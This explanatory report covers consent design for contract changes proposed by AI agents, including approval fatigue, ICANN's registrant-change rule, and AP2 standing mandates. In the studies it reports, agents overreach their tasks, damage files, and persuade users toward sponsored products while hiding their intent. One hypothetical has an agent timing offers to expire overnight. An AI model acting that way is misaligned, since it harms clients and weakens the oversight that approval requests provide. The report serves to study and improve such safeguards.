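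## Writing an approval request that people will read

A person can sign the right terms without reading them. Research on AI agents suggests this happens often, but most of it is about people who supervise an agent, such as programmers using a coding agent. So it is reasonable evidence about how a manager at the broadband company might behave, but weaker evidence about the client.

### Approval fatigue

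Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems in use ask people to approve individual actions as the agent works. A single coding task can produce dozens of requests.

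Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

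Fatigue could explain the drop, but not why most testers approved the command even early on. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was using the results to argue for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People are more careful with some kinds of request. Anthropic reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The difference may only mean that plans need more changes. But a 24-month contract is more like a plan than like one command in a long series, so people may review it more carefully too.

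In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The median time before a review arrived grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because reviewers had longer queues.

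The researchers favour habituation as the explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The drop in comments doesn't settle this, because reviewers would also comment less on better code. Approvals of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Some people turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the requests told the user too little. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

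For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on factors such as trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a company shouldn't treat a manager's history of quick approvals as standing consent for future requests.

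### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people stop an agent that goes beyond its task. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

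One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | People | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
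| Decided on every action | 34 | 59.6% | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| AI model referred some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Having people write their own rules didn't help, because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. Yan warns against reading too much into the last column, because the first two groups saw all seven cases of overreach, while the third saw only those that their own rules sent back to them. People strongly opposed to an action could have chosen "never", which would have removed their refusals from the count.

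The share of overreach blocked is a fairer comparison because it includes all seven actions for everyone. The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything. It also blocked less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was arguably helpful rather than a mistake. More worryingly, people approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so asking managers whether they feel in control is a poor way to check an approval process.

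*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested permissions with limits in a much smaller study of 16 people. Only 3 of them read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make requests go away. Each person tried two designs. One offered permanent permission for a whole tool, and the other offered it within limits, such as searching one folder. People gave permanent permission in 13.3% of decisions with the first design and 46.3% with the second.

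Standing approval is safer when it has limits, and 15 of the 16 people preferred that design. But if people choose "always" just to dismiss requests, many will do so without checking the limits. So the client's request should cover only the 24-month plan, with no checkbox for approving future changes.

### What makes a request easier to judge

Suppose a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better approval request would help people notice such problems in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

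Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
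| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts around the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but that could be chance, since the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence interface.

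Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, which could matter more in practice than in the experiment because most real requests are legitimate. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 requests are wrong and the experiment's rates apply. Switching from the short description to the consequence interface would stop about 6 more wrong changes, but people would also refuse about 57 more correct ones. That is worthwhile if each wrong change costs $500 and each refusal takes up a minute, but not for small corrections to a bill.

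Hossain and colleagues followed four principles. The request repeats the user's own instructions, states the exact action from trusted records rather than the agent's description, puts the combined consequence in one statement, and lets the reader check that statement against the evidence. It should also show when evidence is missing.

The last principle matters because a clear summary can be wrong. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Prominent green checkmarks beside incorrectly confirmed requirements may have contributed. A "verified" badge on the broadband offer could also make people more confident in a wrong judgment.

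### The client's request

The client needs the main terms in the request itself, because few people follow a link to the full contract. In 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation working for the UK government, noted that earlier studies had found opening rates for online terms and privacy policies from under 1% to roughly 20%. Its own tests were more encouraging. Simple changes in presentation raised understanding by up to 36%, and telling customers how long a privacy policy takes to read raised opening rates by 105%, the Behavioural Insights Team reports. But doubling a rate of 1% still leaves 98% of people who never open the document. (The work also informed BS ISO 21800, an international standard on making online terms easier to read, according to BSI, the British standards body.)

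For the 24-month plan, the request could look like this:

> **Do you want to switch to a 24-month contract?**
>
> You asked us for "cheaper broadband". This plan saves you $192 if you stay for 24 months. If you leave earlier, it costs you more than your current plan.

| | Your plan now | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $60 | $52 |
| Minimum term | None | 24 months from 1 January 2027 |
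| Fee for leaving early | None | $200 |
| Total if you stay 24 months | $1,440 | $1,248 |
| Total if you leave after 12 months | $720 | $824 |

> The totals assume your current price stays at $60.
>
> **What you would lose:** You could no longer leave at any time without a fee.
>
> **Who is asking:** Your broadband company is making this offer. Our AI support agent prepared it and works for us, not for you.
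>
> **How to refuse:** You can choose "No, keep my plan". This won't affect your current plan or the help we give you.
>
> **If you don't answer:** The offer ends at noon Eastern Time on 12 December 2026, and your plan stays the same.
>
> **If you say yes:** We also have to approve the offer. The contract becomes binding when we send you a receipt, and you can change your mind until then.
>
> [Yes, switch my plan] [No, keep my plan]
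>
> Offer 1042. Full contract (about 9 minutes to read).

The row for leaving after 12 months is probably the most useful, because clients can't see from "$200 exit fee" alone that the fee is more than they would have saved by then. If the client has mentioned that their lease ends in June, the software should use that date instead, since this client would end up paying more by accepting the offer.

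The request also fits on one or two phone screens. On a call, a voice agent could read out the top three sentences, the fee, and the choice to refuse, then send the rest by text message before taking an answer.

### The company's request

The manager gets the same offer with different warnings:

> **Approve a 24-month contract for account 88310?**
>
> The company would give up $8 a month and couldn't raise the price before January 2029.

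| | Now | If both sides agree |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $60 | $52 |
| Minimum term | None | 24 months from 1 January 2027 |
| Fee for leaving early | None | $200 |
| Revenue if the client stays 24 months | $1,440 | $1,248 |
| Revenue if the client leaves after 12 months | $720 | $824 |

> **Who is asking:** The support agent, after the client asked for "cheaper broadband".
>
> **Why you:** The agent isn't allowed to fix a price for two years.
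>
> **Please check:** Is this the right account? Can our network serve this address until the end of 2028?
>
> **Not known:** How long the client expects to stay.
>
> **If you refuse:** The client stays on the $60 plan.
>
> **If you don't answer:** The offer expires at noon Eastern Time on 12 December 2026.
>
> [Approve] [Refuse]
>
> Offer 1042. Open the conversation, the login record and the full contract.

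As the earlier calculation showed, a second approval is worth having because the two people can catch different mistakes, so the request should emphasize different details for each of them. A client who had to read about network capacity would have less attention left for the exit fee.

The terms in both requests have to be identical, so ordinary software should fill in the price, term, fee and dates from the same change proposal. The agent shouldn't write those lines or be able to leave one out.

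The request should probably also not show the manager or the client that the other has already agreed. The manager might assume that the client has checked the offer, and the client might take the manager's approval as a sign that the offer is good for them, when the manager only checked whether it is good for the company.

### Pressure and manipulation

A client who reads every word can still feel pushed into saying yes, and the simplest way to push people is through the design of the buttons. *SusBench* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which removing the opt-out button from cookie banners raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, as well as evidence that less educated people are more susceptible to manipulative designs. In the broadband request, "yes" and "no" should be the same size, neither should be preselected, and refusing should take one tap.

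Urgency is harder to judge, since every proposal needs a deadline. A week gives the client time to check the lease or ask a flatmate, but a ten-minute countdown mainly prevents that. If the company would make the same offer tomorrow, the agent shouldn't suggest that this is the last chance.

The biggest problem with an approval request may be that the agent argues for its own proposal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but didn't try to persuade people, 26.8% did. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did, so most of the increase came from its arguments.

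Warning people in advance and labeling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the share who chose a sponsored book, which was 55.5%. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias.

The stakes were low, since the book was free and most participants preferred a $1 bonus to the one they had picked. People may be harder to talk into a $200 fee. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that the line "It works for us, not for you" is enough protection by itself.

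A stronger protection is to keep whoever does the persuading from also taking the answer. The US rules on switching telephone companies require the salesperson to leave the verification call. The support agent could stop talking once the consent service shows the request, and a separate help page or a person could answer questions. What the agent said beforehand could still influence the customer. The FCC dealt with that problem in 2018 by banning misrepresentations in sales calls. A broadband company could search its agent's conversations for claims such as "we never really charge the fee" and cancel any consent that followed one.

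The company can also apply pressure by making service depend on consent. Suppose the client's router is broken and the agent offers to fix it once the client accepts the new plan. Someone with no internet will probably accept, even if they expect to move in June. Making the $52 price depend on a 24-month term is different, because the term is part of the deal. The test is whether a client who says no would lose something they already have a right to. If so, the company should provide it first and ask about the plan afterward.

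A client's assistant might also pressure the manager by claiming that another supervisor has already agreed to waive the fee, or that its user will leave within the hour. The manager's request should present these as the client's claims and link to any record that supports them.

### Testing attention with proposals that can't take effect

A company can find out whether its managers read requests by occasionally sending them a bad one. In their proposal for documenting how reliable agents are in financial services, Hsu and colleagues suggest inserting harmless but materially wrong proposals among the real ones. The software intercepts each test before it takes effect. The company measures how many tests the reviewers catch, how long approvals take, and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

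Under their scheme, an agent whose reviewers approve everything by reflex counts as more autonomous than its settings indicate. Likewise, a manager who approves every broadband contract in two seconds hasn't considered whether the company should agree to it.

For the broadband company, a test could work like this:

1. The company tells its managers that it runs tests, but not which requests are tests.
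2. The consent service creates a proposal for an invented account with one serious error, such as a price of $25 instead of $52, or a term of 42 months instead of 24.
3. The service marks the proposal so that it can't reach a client or the billing system, whatever the manager answers.
4. The manager sees it among the ordinary requests and approves or refuses it.
5. The service immediately tells the manager that it was a test and points out the error.

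The test needs its own proposal, separate from any live offer. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the researchers changed only the text on the screen, which was safe because they had set up a special environment. If someone changed only the on-screen text of a live broadband offer, the manager would be approving terms they had never seen.

The company also has to count how many good proposals each team refuses, since a manager who refuses everything would catch every test. It also needs a fair number of tests, because small samples give imprecise results. If a team catches 80 out of 100, its true rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. If one manager catches 8 out of 10, the range is about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to tell the company much about that manager.

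This is one reason not to use the results for discipline. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. They also leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. For example, a manager might learn to spot a $25 price in a test and still miss a real offer on the wrong account.

The company can test an approval request on paid volunteers with invented accounts. It shouldn't send clients fake proposals, because a client could reasonably take one as a real offer, make plans around it, and perhaps hold the company to it. Before accepting a client's yes to an expensive commitment, the company could ask a single question, such as "How much would you pay in total if you left after 12 months?" If the answer is wrong, the page can show the relevant row again.

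### From supervisors to clients

None of these studies tested an agent working for one side that asks the other side to approve a change to their contract, which is the situation that matters most for bilateral consent. The approval studies tested people supervising an agent, often one that was helping them. The book experiment and the UK tests involved consumers, but not changes to their existing contracts.

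Some findings probably apply to clients too. Neither side can judge a consequence it can't see, and the UK tests also found that presentation affects understanding. There is no obvious reason why clients would be less affected than supervisors by missing buttons or confident summaries.

Approval fatigue may work differently for clients than for managers. A manager could see fifty requests a day, while a client might get two a year from the broadband company. But clients also get requests from other companies. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. A client may therefore be tired of approving things before the company asks for anything, which is a reason to make the request look different from a cookie banner.

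The approval rates are the least likely to apply to clients. A supervisor who refuses a request delays their own work, whereas a client who refuses the 24-month plan keeps their current broadband. Clients also have their own money at stake, unlike people in a simulation. Both differences should make clients refuse more often. But many clients know less about contracts than programmers know about code, and the agent's job is to sell to them.

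A company could learn more by showing two versions of the request to a few hundred of its own clients and comparing how many readers of each can say what it would cost to leave after a year.

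## Measuring what the requirement delays and blocks

Requiring both sides' agreement adds the minute it takes to read a request, and it also blocks some changes that clients would have wanted. A client who never opens the approval request stays on the $60 plan, even if they would have been glad to pay $52. No published study appears to measure these effects for AI agents, but a company can estimate them with simple arithmetic, and the domain-name industry has ten years' experience with a similar rule for people.

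### What to count

| Cost | In the broadband example | What the company can record |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The client pays the old price until both sides answer | Hours from proposal to execution |
| No answer | The client means to reply and forgets | Proposals that expire after reaching the client |
| Refusal to gain an advantage | Ben blocks a plan he likes until Ana pays him for the sofa | Refusals that end after an unrelated concession |
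| A party nobody can reach | The email address on the account stopped working in 2023 | Requests that bounce |
| A stalled batch | The company can't shut down an old billing system because three clients haven't agreed to move | Batches on hold, and how many cases hold them up |

Some blocked changes are no loss, because the client ignored an offer they didn't want. To estimate how many clients would have accepted, the company could phone a sample of those whose offers expired. If 40 out of 100 say they would have accepted, the share among all clients with expired offers is probably between about 31% and 50%.

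Refusals meant to gain an advantage are the hardest to count, because Ben clicks the same button whether he dislikes the plan or wants money for the sofa.

### Response rates and delays

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes that both sides would approve if they considered them. If 98% of principals and 70% of clients respond, independently of each other, then 98% × 70% = 68.6% of the changes, or 686, go through.

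Of the 314 changes that fail, 300 fail because the client doesn't answer (in six of these the principal doesn't answer either), and only 14 fail because of the principal alone. Getting every manager to respond would let 14 more changes go through, while raising the clients' response rate from 70% to 80% would let 98 more through. Independence matters little here, because between 680 and 700 changes go through however the two sides' responses are related.

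For the people who do respond, suppose the times are exponential, with a mean of 2 hours for principals and 24 for clients. (Exponential means that someone who hasn't answered yet is equally likely to answer in the next hour, however long they have had the request.) Asking one side after the other takes 2 + 24 = 26 hours on average. If the company asks both at once, it waits only for the slower answer, which takes

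2 + 24 − 1 / (1/2 + 1/24) ≈ 24.2 hours.

Asking both sides at once saves less than two hours because the client is usually slower to answer. A manager who answered instantly would save only about nine more minutes. If clients took 12 hours on average instead of 24, the wait would fall to about 12.3 hours.

There is a reasonable case for asking the client first. Managers would then review 700 proposals instead of 1,000, and the extra delay would be less than two hours per change. But a manager may refuse an offer the client has already accepted, which will annoy the client.

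Some waits are also much longer than the average. With these numbers, 5% of the clients who eventually answer take more than three days. A three-day deadline would pass before those clients answered, and a one-day deadline would pass before 37% did. Real delays probably vary more than this, because someone who hasn't answered after three days may well have forgotten. A reminder is therefore likely to help more than a longer deadline.

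The requirement delays batches most when the company waits for every client to agree before moving any account. If 100 clients each take 24 hours on average and all of them answer, the last answer arrives after about 124 hours, or just over five days. If each client has a 1% chance of never answering, the chance that all 100 answer is only 37%. The company should therefore move each account as soon as its own client agrees, and plan from the start for the few clients who never answer.

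### A break-even test

The earlier test for whether to ask someone compared the harm that asking prevents with the time it takes. A fuller test also counts the valid changes that never happen. Requiring consent pays when

*e* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *b* × *v*,

where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong ones that the requirement stops, *L* the loss from each wrong change, *c* the cost per request, *b* the share of valid changes lost, and *v* the value of each valid change.

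Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, each wrong change costs $400, and the requirement stops 70% of them. It then saves 2% × 70% × $400 = $5.60 per proposal. If each request for agreement costs $0.50 and the company loses 30% of valid changes, worth $15 each, the requirement costs $0.50 + 98% × 30% × $15 = $4.91 per proposal, for a net gain of $0.69. At a 1% error rate, the savings fall to $2.80 and the cost rises to $4.96, so the requirement loses money. It breaks even at an error rate of about 1.8%.

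Lost changes account for $4.41 of the $4.91 cost, and the requests account for the rest. A company that measures only the time people spend on approvals will miss most of that cost.

Measuring *s* can also overstate how many errors clients catch, because unanswered requests stop wrong changes too. If 30% of clients never answer, the gate stops 30% of wrong changes without anyone reviewing them. It then stops 70% overall if the clients who do answer catch only 57% of the errors they see. If nobody ever answered, the gate would stop every error, but also every valid change. The company should therefore count refusals and expired requests separately. It should also keep measuring, because approval fatigue could lower the share of errors that people catch.

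Suppose reminders cut the share of clients who never answer from 30% to 10%, and the clients who answer still catch 57% of errors. The requirement then stops about 61% of wrong changes instead of 70%, because fewer of them lapse for lack of an answer. The gain falls to about $4.90 per proposal, but the cost falls to about $2. The requirement would be worth its cost at any error rate above about 0.8%.

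#### When the client has a right to be asked

If the calculation doesn't justify the requirement at a 1% error rate, that alone doesn't entitle the company to put clients on the 24-month plan without asking them.

The sum combines the gains and losses of different people. Without the requirement, 99 clients might gain $15 each while one loses $400. That is a net gain of $1,085, but the client who lost $400 never agreed to take that loss so the others could save money.

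To work out the sum, the company also has to know which changes are wrong, and for a new contract it can only find that out by asking the client. In any case, a client who hasn't agreed to the $200 fee generally doesn't owe it, even if the average client would have done well.

The break-even test is more useful where the company has a choice, such as whether to ask the client to confirm a change that requires only notice, or whether to pay for reminders. It may also show that a legally required consent is expensive, which is a good reason to make the request easier to answer.

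A body that sets rules for everyone can reasonably weigh the drawbacks of a consent requirement against its benefits. ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, did this with much worse data than the comparison requires.

### ICANN's rule on changing a domain name's owner

ICANN is the nonprofit that coordinates domain names such as example.com. It sets rules for registrars, the companies that register those names for people. The person or organisation that holds a name is its registrant. Since 1 December 2016, ICANN's *Transfer Policy* has required registrars to get confirmation from both the old and the new registrant before making a material change of registrant.

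A material change is any change that isn't a typographical correction. The policy includes:

- a change to the registrant's name or organisation that doesn't look like a mere correction
- any change to the name or organisation that comes with a new address or phone number
- any change to the registrant's email address

Changing "oJhn Smith" to "John Smith" is a correction, for example. Registrars may be stricter and treat every change of name as material.

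Suppose Ana sells a domain name to Ben. The registrar must ask each of them to confirm through a secure method, such as a code sent by text message. If either doesn't confirm within the time the registrar sets, which can be up to 60 days, the request lapses. Once both have confirmed, the registrar makes the change within a day and notifies them. Ben then can't move the name to another registrar for 60 days, unless Ana's registrar let her opt out of this lock and she did so before requesting the change.

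Ana and Ben may each authorise a person or company, called a "designated agent", to confirm for them. The process doesn't apply when the registrar changes the details because of a court order or an abuse complaint, among other exceptions.

GNSO's *Final Report on the Transfer Policy Review Policy Development Process* (2025) lists the rule's original aims as making the process consistent across registrars, ensuring that someone had authorised each change, helping to deal with theft, and letting registrants update their details and transfer their names freely. GNSO is the part of ICANN that develops policy for domain names such as those ending in .com. The lock was mainly a protection against theft. A thief who has broken into an account may want to move the name to another registrar, because the victim's registrar can then no longer simply change it back.

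### Complaints and data

OpenSRS, the wholesale business of the registrar Tucows, reported that transfers between registrars jumped in late 2016, probably because registrants wanted to switch before the 60-day lock took effect, and that complaints about the lock began immediately afterwards. ICANN's support centre reported that the questions it received about transfers were mostly about the lock or getting the code that a transfer requires.

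Evidence about theft is much thinner. GNSO's working group looked at complaints to ICANN's compliance department from September 2020 to October 2023.

| Complaint | Received | Closed as invalid | Sent to the registrar or registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change of registrant | 205 | 169 | 42 |
| Unauthorised move to another registrar | 780 | 679 | 88 |

(The last two columns don't add up to the totals, and the working group doesn't explain why.)

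From 2009 to 2017, people moved domain names between registrars nearly 5 million times a year. If the volume stayed similar after that, ICANN passed on fewer than one complaint for every 100,000 moves.

But a rule that prevented theft would also lead to few complaints. Victims usually go to their registrar first, and the working group asked for data on those cases but received none. Around 2018, privacy law led public directories to stop showing most registrants' email addresses, which thieves had used to choose their targets. Members of the group recalled fewer reports of theft after that, though they had no count. The group acknowledged that it couldn't tell from the data whether the rule was meeting its goals.

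### Separating the confirmations from the lock

The confirmations and the lock took effect together, so comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects, though their drawbacks are easier to tell apart.

The confirmations delay the change until both people answer and block it if one of them doesn't. With the invented response times above, confirmation would take about a day. The lock doesn't delay the change, but it stops the new registrant from moving the name to another registrar for the next 60 days, even if both people confirmed within a minute.

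Most of the documented frustration is about the lock. The lock also caused trouble for companies that wanted to move a large portfolio of domain names to one registrar after an acquisition or merger. People could avoid it by changing registrar first and registrant second, and under the policy, registrars are to advise them to do this.

The two sides confirming a change were also often the same person. Someone who changes their name after getting married, for example, is both the old registrant and the new one. Turbify, which sells domain names, tells customers who change details other than their email address that they will receive two notices and must approve both. A second approval from the same person at the same address adds almost no protection.

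Many registrants never confirmed changes themselves. Registrars and resellers often approved changes as designated agents for customers, who sometimes didn't know they had granted this power. Registrars acting as designated agents also commonly opted out of the lock on the registrant's behalf. The working group concluded that this left the lock with little or no security value. Because the rule was often bypassed, the complaint figures are also weak evidence of what real confirmation by two people would achieve.

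The group might have been able to compare theft rates for names with and without the lock, since some registrars offered an opt-out and others didn't. It might also have compared changes that registrants confirmed themselves with changes that a designated agent approved. Differences in registrars' customers and security would have made both comparisons imperfect, but either would have been more informative than a total number of complaints. The group would have needed the registrars' own records for both.

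### Replacing confirmation with notice

In February 2025 the working group recommended removing the two confirmations, the 60-day lock, and the designated agent role. Instead, the registrar would notify the registrant within 24 hours after a material change. The notice would list which details had changed and when, and explain how to reverse an invalid change. If the email address had changed, the notice would go to the old one. The notices would be on by default, but registrars could let registrants opt out.

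The group kept the definition of a material change, so the only difference would be what the registrar has to do about one.

It gave several reasons for dropping the confirmations. A thief who controls the registrant's email can also confirm the change. A registrant who updates their own details has presumably agreed to the update, so asking again uses personal data "without true purpose". The requests also often confused people.

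The argument that stolen email favors notice is weaker than it looks, because a notice sent to a hijacked mailbox also reaches the thief. Confirmation could stop a thief who had the account password but no access to the mailbox or phone, whereas a notice would only alert the victim afterwards. The better argument for notice is that it burdens honest registrants much less. Whether that justifies the extra thefts depends on how many there would be, which nobody has measured.

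To make up for the lost lock, the group recommended tighter security for transfer codes and a standard 30-day wait after each move between registrars. The wait gives a victim time to act before a thief can move the domain name again, but it starts only after the name has left the victim's registrar.

#### Objections

ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) describes the 11 comments the Board received on the plan. Four broadly supported the plan, and none appears to have asked to keep both confirmations.

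The registrars' group worried that removing part of the old policy could let a registrant change their contact details during a trademark dispute. ICANN staff replied that the rules for those disputes already require registrars to prevent this. That reply seems adequate for disputes under those rules.

Tucows supported the plan but wanted a robust process for reversing transfers, including a cheap way for registrants to bring disputes themselves, as Partov (2025) wrote for the company. This is probably the most important criticism. Notifying people after a change protects them only if they can get it reversed, and the working group merely recommended studying a dispute process that registrants could start. If a registrar ignores a victim, the victim will know about the theft but have little remedy.

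In *My Comments To The ICANN Board Regarding The Transfer Policy Final Report* (2025), George Kirikos's company, Leap of Faith Financial Services, urged the Board to reject the plan. It wanted a "push" system, in which the registrant tells the current registrar where to send the name, so that no transfer code can be stolen on the way. This proposal concerns moves between registrars more than confirmation by two registrants. But the company also complained that registrars dominated the working group, which matters for a decision about consent because registrars pay to run the confirmations while registrants suffer most from a theft. The complaint doesn't show that the group was wrong, though, since registrants disliked the lock too.

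#### Where the rule stands

GNSO's council approved all 47 of the group's recommendations on 12 March 2025. The Board considered them on 7 June 2026, according to ICANN's *Agenda* (2026), and OpenSRS's *ICANN86 Policy Recap* reports that the Board has adopted them. OpenSRS welcomed the removal of a process it considers "more of a burden than benefit" to domain owners.

Adoption doesn't end the old rule. ICANN still has to turn the recommendations into a new policy with the help of an implementation team, and registrars will need time to change their systems. Sekiewicz, in *Webinar Recap*, gave late 2026 as the estimated date for implementation, but that was before the Board's approval, which took more than a year. The two confirmations therefore still appear to be required in December 2026. (Some registrars did change their transfer process in August 2026, but Realtime Register's *ICANN Updates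 gTLD Transfer Policy from 4 August 2026* shows that its changes concern which contact authorises a move between registrars.)

### What carries over to AI agents

The main argument against the confirmations is that a registrant who updates their own email address has already shown that they want the update. This argument doesn't apply to the 24-month broadband plan, because the company's agent proposes the change and the client hasn't shown that they want it.

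ICANN's rule also had to address a different danger, thieves who might control the registrant's mailbox. An agent that picks the wrong Yara by mistake doesn't control either customer's mailbox, so confirmation is more useful against an agent's mistakes than against theft. That advantage disappears when the agent is helping a thief who has already taken over the account.

The broadband company also has more to gain from skipping a confirmation than a registrar does. It is selling the contract, so it may gain a two-year customer, while a registrar usually has no stake in who owns a name and would just save itself some work.

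The problem with designated agents does apply here. A broadband company could write terms that let its own support agent approve changes for the client. The records would then show two approvals for every change and a high response rate, even though the client had decided nothing. A company that measures completion should therefore record who gave each approval, and count the client's own approvals separately from those given on the client's behalf.

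Deadlines also invite abuse. Under ICANN's policy, a registrar that receives a domain name has four hours to answer an urgent message about a suspicious transfer. If it doesn't answer in time, the old registrar can ask to have the transfer undone. Registrars told the working group that some of their competitors send these messages at night or on public holidays, hoping the recipient will miss the deadline. The group recommended allowing 24 hours instead. An AI agent could do the same to thousands of clients, by offering refunds at midnight that expire at 4am, for instance. Comparing response rates by the hour and day of the request would help reveal this.

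Companies can also avoid ICANN's difficulty in separating the effects of the different parts of its rule. Where the law doesn't require confirmation, a company could ask for it on a random half of changes of one type and only send notice of the other half. It would have to check both halves for errors in the same way, for example by calling a random sample of clients.

If 2% of proposals are wrong and confirmation stops 70% of those errors, a company that checked all 1,000 proposals in each half would find about 20 wrong changes that took effect with notice and about 6 with confirmation. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 proposals in each half, it would expect about two wrong changes with notice and fewer than one with confirmation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

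## When advance consent, notice or reversal can replace a fresh agreement

Asking both sides about every material change is slow, and some clients never answer. A company can instead get agreement in advance, give notice and wait for objections, or make the change and offer to undo it. Each is enough for some changes, but none is a good way to put a client on the 24-month broadband plan unless the client has already agreed to a long commitment.

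### Standing consent

A draft posted with the IETF, an internet standards body, explains why agents need limits set in advance. An agent may carry out thousands of actions for every decision a person makes. There is little point in delegating if a person has to decide on each action, but without any limits the agent can do anything later.

The most developed form of standing consent for agents is AP2's open mandate, in which a user signs limits rather than a particular purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the process:

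1. The shopping agent drafts the limits, and the trusted surface shows them to the user.
2. The user approves, and the trusted surface signs two open mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for what it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the offer.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact offer and sends them with the open ones.
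5. The merchant checks the offer against the purchase limits. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment limits.
6. If either can't confirm that the offer meets the limits, it can return an error called `unresolved_constraint`, which can bring the user back to decide on the exact offer.

A limit that the checking software doesn't recognise counts as failed, so a merchant can't ignore "no exit fee" just because its system has no such field. This matters for contracts because AP2 has limits on details such as the amount, the payee, the payment date and the items in the cart, but none on the length of a commitment. Others can add new kinds of limit by defining a name, a format and a method of checking, so broadband companies and the makers of assistants would have to agree on one for commitment length.

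Suppose a client on the $60 monthly plan gives an assistant these limits:

- **Price:** at most $55 in any month, including fees
- **Commitment:** no longer than now, so no minimum term and no exit fee
- **Service:** at least the current speed, at the same address
- **Expiry:** 31 December 2026, or after one switch if that comes sooner
- **Any other change:** ask me

On 10 December, the assistant finds three offers.

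| Offer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $52 a month for 24 months, $200 to leave early | Ask the client | The commitment is longer |
| $54 a month, no minimum term or exit fee | Accept | It meets every limit |
| $49 a month for six months, then $66, no minimum term | Ask the client | The price passes $55 in month seven |

The $49 offer shows why the limit includes the words "in any month". Software that compared only the first bill with $55 would accept the offer. A client who left after six months would save $66, but one who stayed for two years would pay $42 more than on the old plan. The assistant would also have to ask about the $54 offer if it arrived on 3 January.

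The company can also give standing consent, such as by letting its agent sell the $54 plan to any monthly client until the end of the year. When both standing consents cover an offer, both sides have already agreed, so nobody needs to click anything.

#### How standing consent fails

Under AP2, the merchant checks the purchase limits, and the companies that handle the payment check only the payment limits. A new limit on commitments would presumably be a purchase limit, so the broadband company would be checking whether the client had allowed a sale that the company itself wants to make. The client's side should therefore do its own check. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check a closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

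Mismatched units are a risk for limits as well as prices. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* specifies the maximum amount in whole cents but gives 100.50 in its example. Software that expects dollars would read a monthly limit of 5,500 cents as $5,500.

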